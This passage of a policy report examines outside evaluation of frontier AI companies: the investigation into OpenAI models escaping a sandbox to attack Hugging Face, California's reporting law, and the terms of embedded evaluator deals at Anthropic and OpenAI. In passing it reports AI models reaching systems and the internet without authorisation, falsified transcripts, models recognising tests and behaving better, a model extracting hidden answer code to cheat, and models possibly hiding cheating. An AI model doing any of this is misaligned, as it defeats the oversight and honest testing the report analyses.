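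Few auditors would admit to this pressure in print. The admission makes the report more trustworthy in one respect, because readers know the pressure was towards leniency, but they still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, and a wish to stay on good terms would probably affect tone the most.

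METR's policy of taking no payment spares it the pressure on the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who had a reason to please the plants that might hire them again. But METR still has a reason to keep OpenAI willing to share data, which it can't get elsewhere. Readers can allow for this by giving more weight to findings that OpenAI would not have liked, such as the falsified transcripts, than to the investigators' praise for its cooperation.

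### A strong precedent or a weak one

The investigators call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, which companies rarely share. It invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps, and repeated their test of its first selection even though the result was unflattering. It did this while still conducting its own investigation.

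Critics object mainly to the limits on the inquiry. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but hardly addressed OpenAI's organizational failures, and that it is still unclear what the company knew and when. Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that this was the only external investigation of a serious incident, and that three researchers did it in six days without access to the main model.

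Other companies would do well to copy OpenAI's sharing of data, but not its control over the questions. OpenAI said it chose June 26 as the starting date because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day. The investigators had no authority to check this, and the late-May warning fell outside the period they could examine. OpenAI disclosed that warning itself, but a company with more to hide could choose its dates just as freely and disclose nothing. Investigators with access to the same records could have chosen their own starting date without putting any more trade secrets at risk.

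A government can ask questions that a company would prefer to avoid. Mission Local reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation and that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI with little success.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold".

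There appear to be two reasons. Nobody was hurt, and according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The article also says that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion makes sense for most tests, because developers try to provoke dangerous behavior in a closed environment and might test less if they had to report every time they succeeded. That reason no longer applies once a model leaves the test environment and enters another company's systems.

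A broader reporting duty would have changed little about the July disclosure, since OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection. It might have mattered more in the spring. If the law had covered agents that gain unauthorized internet access, and the reporting period had started when OpenAI's team noticed this in late May, a report would have been due by about mid-June, weeks before the attack. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

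## Evaluators working inside AI companies

The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to go much further by giving embedded outside evaluators access close to an employee's and letting them publish what they found. By early December, Anthropic had admitted a team from METR on roughly those terms, and OpenAI had reached narrower agreements with four organizations.

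### The September promises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the first to promise access for embedded evaluators, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), he said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI on September 12, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

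Anthropic and OpenAI also made a vaguer commitment by joining the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by hiring an outside firm to test a finished model, which most of the companies were already doing.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every frontier AI company to accept at least five conditions:

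- **Independence.** An AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- **Several evaluators.** They should have different expertise and be free to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
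- **Protection from retaliation.** This includes protection from lawsuits and from losing their funding after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' data is an exception.

Several signatories run evaluation organizations, including Transluce and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), so they would gain work and influence if companies agreed. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, have less to gain.

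The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use it. The letter's signatories cite AEF-1 as an example of the terms they want, but say that evaluators need far more standards and enforcement.

Two further proposals appeared within days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research group GovAI on September 21, recommends that evaluators start with three subjects: how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned with its intentions. The work would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One of its requests is time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin (2026)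 reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

Such delays are common in computer security, where a published flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it. They make less sense for a finding about management. If a company released a model before its safety committee had met, attackers could not use that information, and the company could not undo the decision.

### What tests of a finished model miss

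Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is insufficient.

Companies use their models internally long before releasing them. The main model in the July attack was an internal research model, so a test scheduled for the week before a public launch would have come too late.

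Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as how OpenAI's staff handled the alert in June. An evaluator could test a model for months without learning what staff decide in such cases or which uses the monitoring covers.

The third reason is evaluation awareness: models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave better than they otherwise would. OpenAI has acknowledged that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. It found that reasoning about being tested increased while it trained o3 and later models to be more capable.

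In an invented example, an old model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it does not recognize as tests, and it recognizes one test in five. A new model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it does not recognize as tests, and it recognizes four tests in five. If neither model misbehaves when it recognizes a test, the old one will misbehave in 0.8% of tests and the new one in 0.4%. The new model will therefore appear safer, even though it is twice as likely to misbehave in real use.

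When Apollo Research tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model misbehaved much less often than its predecessors, but it also wrote much more often that it might be in a test. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", meaning its written reasoning. This made Apollo less confident that the model had really improved. Argon also did so well on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage that the results gave little indication of the limits of that ability.

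Short deadlines make these difficulties worse. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Government evaluators may also run out of time or access. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not verify this.

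In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate how long a software task it could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Cheating was a problem in this test, and the model did it more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length |
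|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | About 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The middle estimate's margin of error ran from 13 hours to more than 11,000.

METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because it was easy to see and OpenAI had reported similar incidents from its own use of the model. That suggested OpenAI would also catch worse behavior. But if the next model cheats much less, it may have become more honest or it may have learned to hide its cheating, and the test results would be the same either way. METR believes evaluators can't tell which has happened through ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to internal systems.

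An evaluator inside the company could compare successive versions of the model from the same training run. A gradual decline in cheating while the developers were rewarding honest work would be encouraging. But if cheating vanished just after they began penalizing any reasoning that mentioned it, the model might only have stopped mentioning it. The evaluator could also read records of the model's ordinary work for the company's engineers, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

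Inside access also limits the evidence to a small number of invited organizations, so nobody else can repeat their work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The signatories of the Forum's letter also want embedded evaluation to complement, not replace, public disclosure and wider access for researchers.

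### The dispute over publication

OpenAI had given itself a good deal of control over earlier evaluations. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers, which required the testers to submit any publication for the company's written approval. The contracts' definition of confidential information included the output of unreleased models, the testers' own work product and the terms of the contract. Without OpenAI's consent, a tester might have been unable to publish a finding or explain why it couldn't.

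OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In June, METR had an informal understanding that the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report would cover only confidential material. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The warning was justified even though OpenAI never used this right, because an informal understanding would have given METR little protection in a serious disagreement.

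Amodei's and Altman's statements in September seemed to end this kind of control. A month later, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One said the companies were discussing having employees observe embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one AI company at a time.

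The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organization that held the secrets of two rival AI companies would be a much more attractive target.

An employee watching the evaluators would do little to stop outside attackers and might keep other employees from speaking freely. An engineer who thinks a safety test was badly designed is less likely to say so to an evaluator in front of a colleague. Secure computers on the company's premises would protect secrets while interfering less with these conversations.

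Trade secrets can be hard to separate from safety findings. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's new training method makes its models more likely to deceive users. The method may be worth a great deal to competitors, but it is also the cause of the problem. If the evaluator reports the deception and leaves out the method, readers learn the conclusion without most of the evidence, and other companies using the same method won't know that the warning applies to them. Someone outside the company's management, such as a regulator or an independent committee, would have to read the full report to judge whether the redaction was fair.

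### What Anthropic and Google have done

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models over the past year. The new team's six members have company equipment and desks. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). According to its headline, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

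EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. This power is narrower than a veto, since METR can publish a report Anthropic dislikes, but how much narrower depends on what counts as sensitive. Removing whole findings could change a report's conclusion even if the company never edits the conclusion itself, whereas removing the details of an attack on the company's security would have little effect on it.

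In early November, METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of its models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic had little commercial reason to want that debate, so the publication is some evidence that METR can release results that are inconvenient for the company it assesses.

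Anthropic also works with SecureBio and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Its largest arrangement is with Accenture, the consultancy that helped develop Rotterdam's welfare model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes plans to test models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment, and check their safeguards. Evaluators with employee-like access could also follow decisions about training and release, talk to staff, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. These last tasks resemble the compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028, but an embedded team can watch people make decisions instead of relying on records, as an annual auditor must.

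Apart from Apollo's tests of Argon, Google has instead worked on ways to keep an evaluator's questions secret from the company. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes three members of Google DeepMind who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Keeping the prompts secret prevents a company from training its model on them, and would let a government use classified material in a test. But an evaluator using this method would learn nothing about internal use or how staff respond to an alert, so it can't replace the embedded evaluators that Hassabis endorsed.

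### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its partners on November 16. Each has a different job:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.
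- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks from early December.

The subjects are well chosen because three of the four organizations will look at training or internal use, which ordinary tests before release leave out. METR will be able to run earlier versions of the model, read records of its training and set its own priorities within the agreed limits, whereas the July investigators could not run the main model.

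Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and does not mention the promise. Mowshowitz sees this as an apparent retreat from a much stronger commitment.

The partners' descriptions support him on access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce's staff will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected alignment tests, many transcripts and documents that set out OpenAI's case for safety. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves each member of the team after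 checking for security problems and conflicts of interest.

Employees learn a lot from casual conversation, and the evaluators will have much less of it. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships.

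Giving evaluators access to OpenAI's Slack would be a large concession, because the messages include personnel disputes and business plans unrelated to safety. But Slack is also where staff might first discuss a decision like the one in June to let the ExploitGym run continue. OpenAI could let evaluators search only the channels used by the safety and security teams.

OpenAI's controls on publication are looser than in 2025, though they leave some large gaps. The table compares the terms for two embedded teams with the Forum's letter:

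| | Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as senior staff doing comparable work | Almost the same as the risk assessment team | A handful of models and selected records |
| Who controls the text | Evaluator | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce, except for the limits below |
| Redaction | Temporary, to protect listed interests | Certain sensitive findings | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
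| Findings on internal-only models | Published, after any redaction | Part of what METR can assess | Not published |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce could find that such a model deceives its users inside OpenAI, but its public report can cover only released models. If Transluce had been at OpenAI in June under these terms, it could not have published its results on the main model in the Hugging Face attack. This leaves the public uninformed about internal use, one of the main reasons for sending evaluators inside.

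"Other non-public information" is also broad, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Apollo's terms usefully bar OpenAI from requesting removals simply because a finding is unfavorable, though OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

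Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was off for a weekend in October. If the system logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can mention the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions, but can't include the engineer's account. This protects readers from false rumors, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over the report where its records are worst.

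Both teams can tell readers about these limits. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement. It is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, whose terms were confidential. A reader who knows that OpenAI refused six of ten requests can discount a favorable report, even without knowing what they would have revealed.

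Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report, whereas the attorney general in Illinois has no explicit right to an unredacted audit report. But the committee is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI, and Transluce cannot appeal to anyone outside the two organizations.

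### Where these arrangements fall on a scale of assurance

Calling evaluators "embedded" describes where they work but gives little indication of how far to trust their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage of AVERI and 47 co-authors, defines four AI Assurance Levels for grading that trust, Mint Research reports. The lowest level covers time-limited audits of a system, while the highest requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

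By that measure, OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce rank near the bottom. One lasts four months and the other six weeks, and both teams depend heavily on what OpenAI decides to show them. The agreements go beyond earlier tests because they cover training and internal use, but an evaluator who can't choose which records to see has little protection against a company that withholds the worst ones.

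METR's position at Anthropic is probably higher. Broad access to internal systems lets the team look for records that nobody offered it, so Anthropic could hide a problem from METR only by also hiding it from its own risk assessors. A lasting presence would also help, because a company can prepare more easily for a six-week visit than for one with no end date.

Neither arrangement is close to the top level. Even a cooperative company can supply false records, as the transcripts from July showed. To reach the top level, an evaluator would need records that neither the company nor its models could alter, such as logs sent directly to a computer the evaluator controls. It would also need a way to confirm that the company had disclosed every large training run. Electricity use or chip records might help, since it would be difficult for a company to hide tens of thousands of chips running for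 months.

Even the lower levels could be useful if companies stated them accurately. When a company writes in a system card that "independent experts assessed this model", it could mean three days of questions or four months inside the company. Readers could tell which from a published level, provided someone other than the company assigned it.

### Who pays, and who gets invited back

Evaluators' income and future careers may depend on the companies they assess. The organizations now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI handle this in several ways.

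METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is also unpaid for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and office space. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and does not let staff evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest.

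Apollo argues that evaluation should grow into an ordinary industry, like auditing, and industries need income. Donors are an imperfect source, because they have opinions about AI and can withdraw their money. But banning payment by results does not stop evaluators from wanting another contract, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. The size of the contract also matters, because an organization that gets 40% of its income from one AI company might have to dismiss staff if it lost the contract, while one that gets 2% could afford the loss. Evaluators could publish these percentages without revealing trade secrets.

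Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it has other reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. It helps businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when those customers trust AI products. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, Accenture would not meet the letter's condition against other significant business.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times the total METR raised. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic concedes that pooled or government money would be better than company funding. Anthropic could have paid its share into a common fund from the start and let an independent board choose the evaluators. That would have created the same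 capacity and given Accenture less reason to please Anthropic.

Goodfire fits the Forum's idea of independence least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may be valuable, and the refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but it is better treated as a supplier with a stake in the customer, which makes it a second party.

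People also move between evaluators and AI companies. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded a group that promotes audits of companies like OpenAI. That experience probably helps him know what to ask for. Evaluators who hope to work next at the company they are evaluating are more worrying. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments address this directly with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. However, the field is small, and a long cooling-off period deters some good researchers who won't take an evaluation job that closes off the largest employers.

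The companies want to stop evaluators from working for two of them at once, which raises a similar problem. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a rule applied to individuals, METR could use separate teams but would need twice as many experts. If it applied to whole organizations, METR would have to choose between them, and nobody outside government could compare the two companies' internal safeguards.

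Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of the published terms obliges a company to delay a model because an embedded evaluator objects. The evaluators can report a problem to the public or, in Transluce's case, to a board committee, but the company decides what to do.

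The company also decides whether evaluators may return. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI end in January, and both sides intend to follow up in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and deeper access. They have not finalized the details, so OpenAI will be able to settle the terms of the second assessment after reading the findings of the first.
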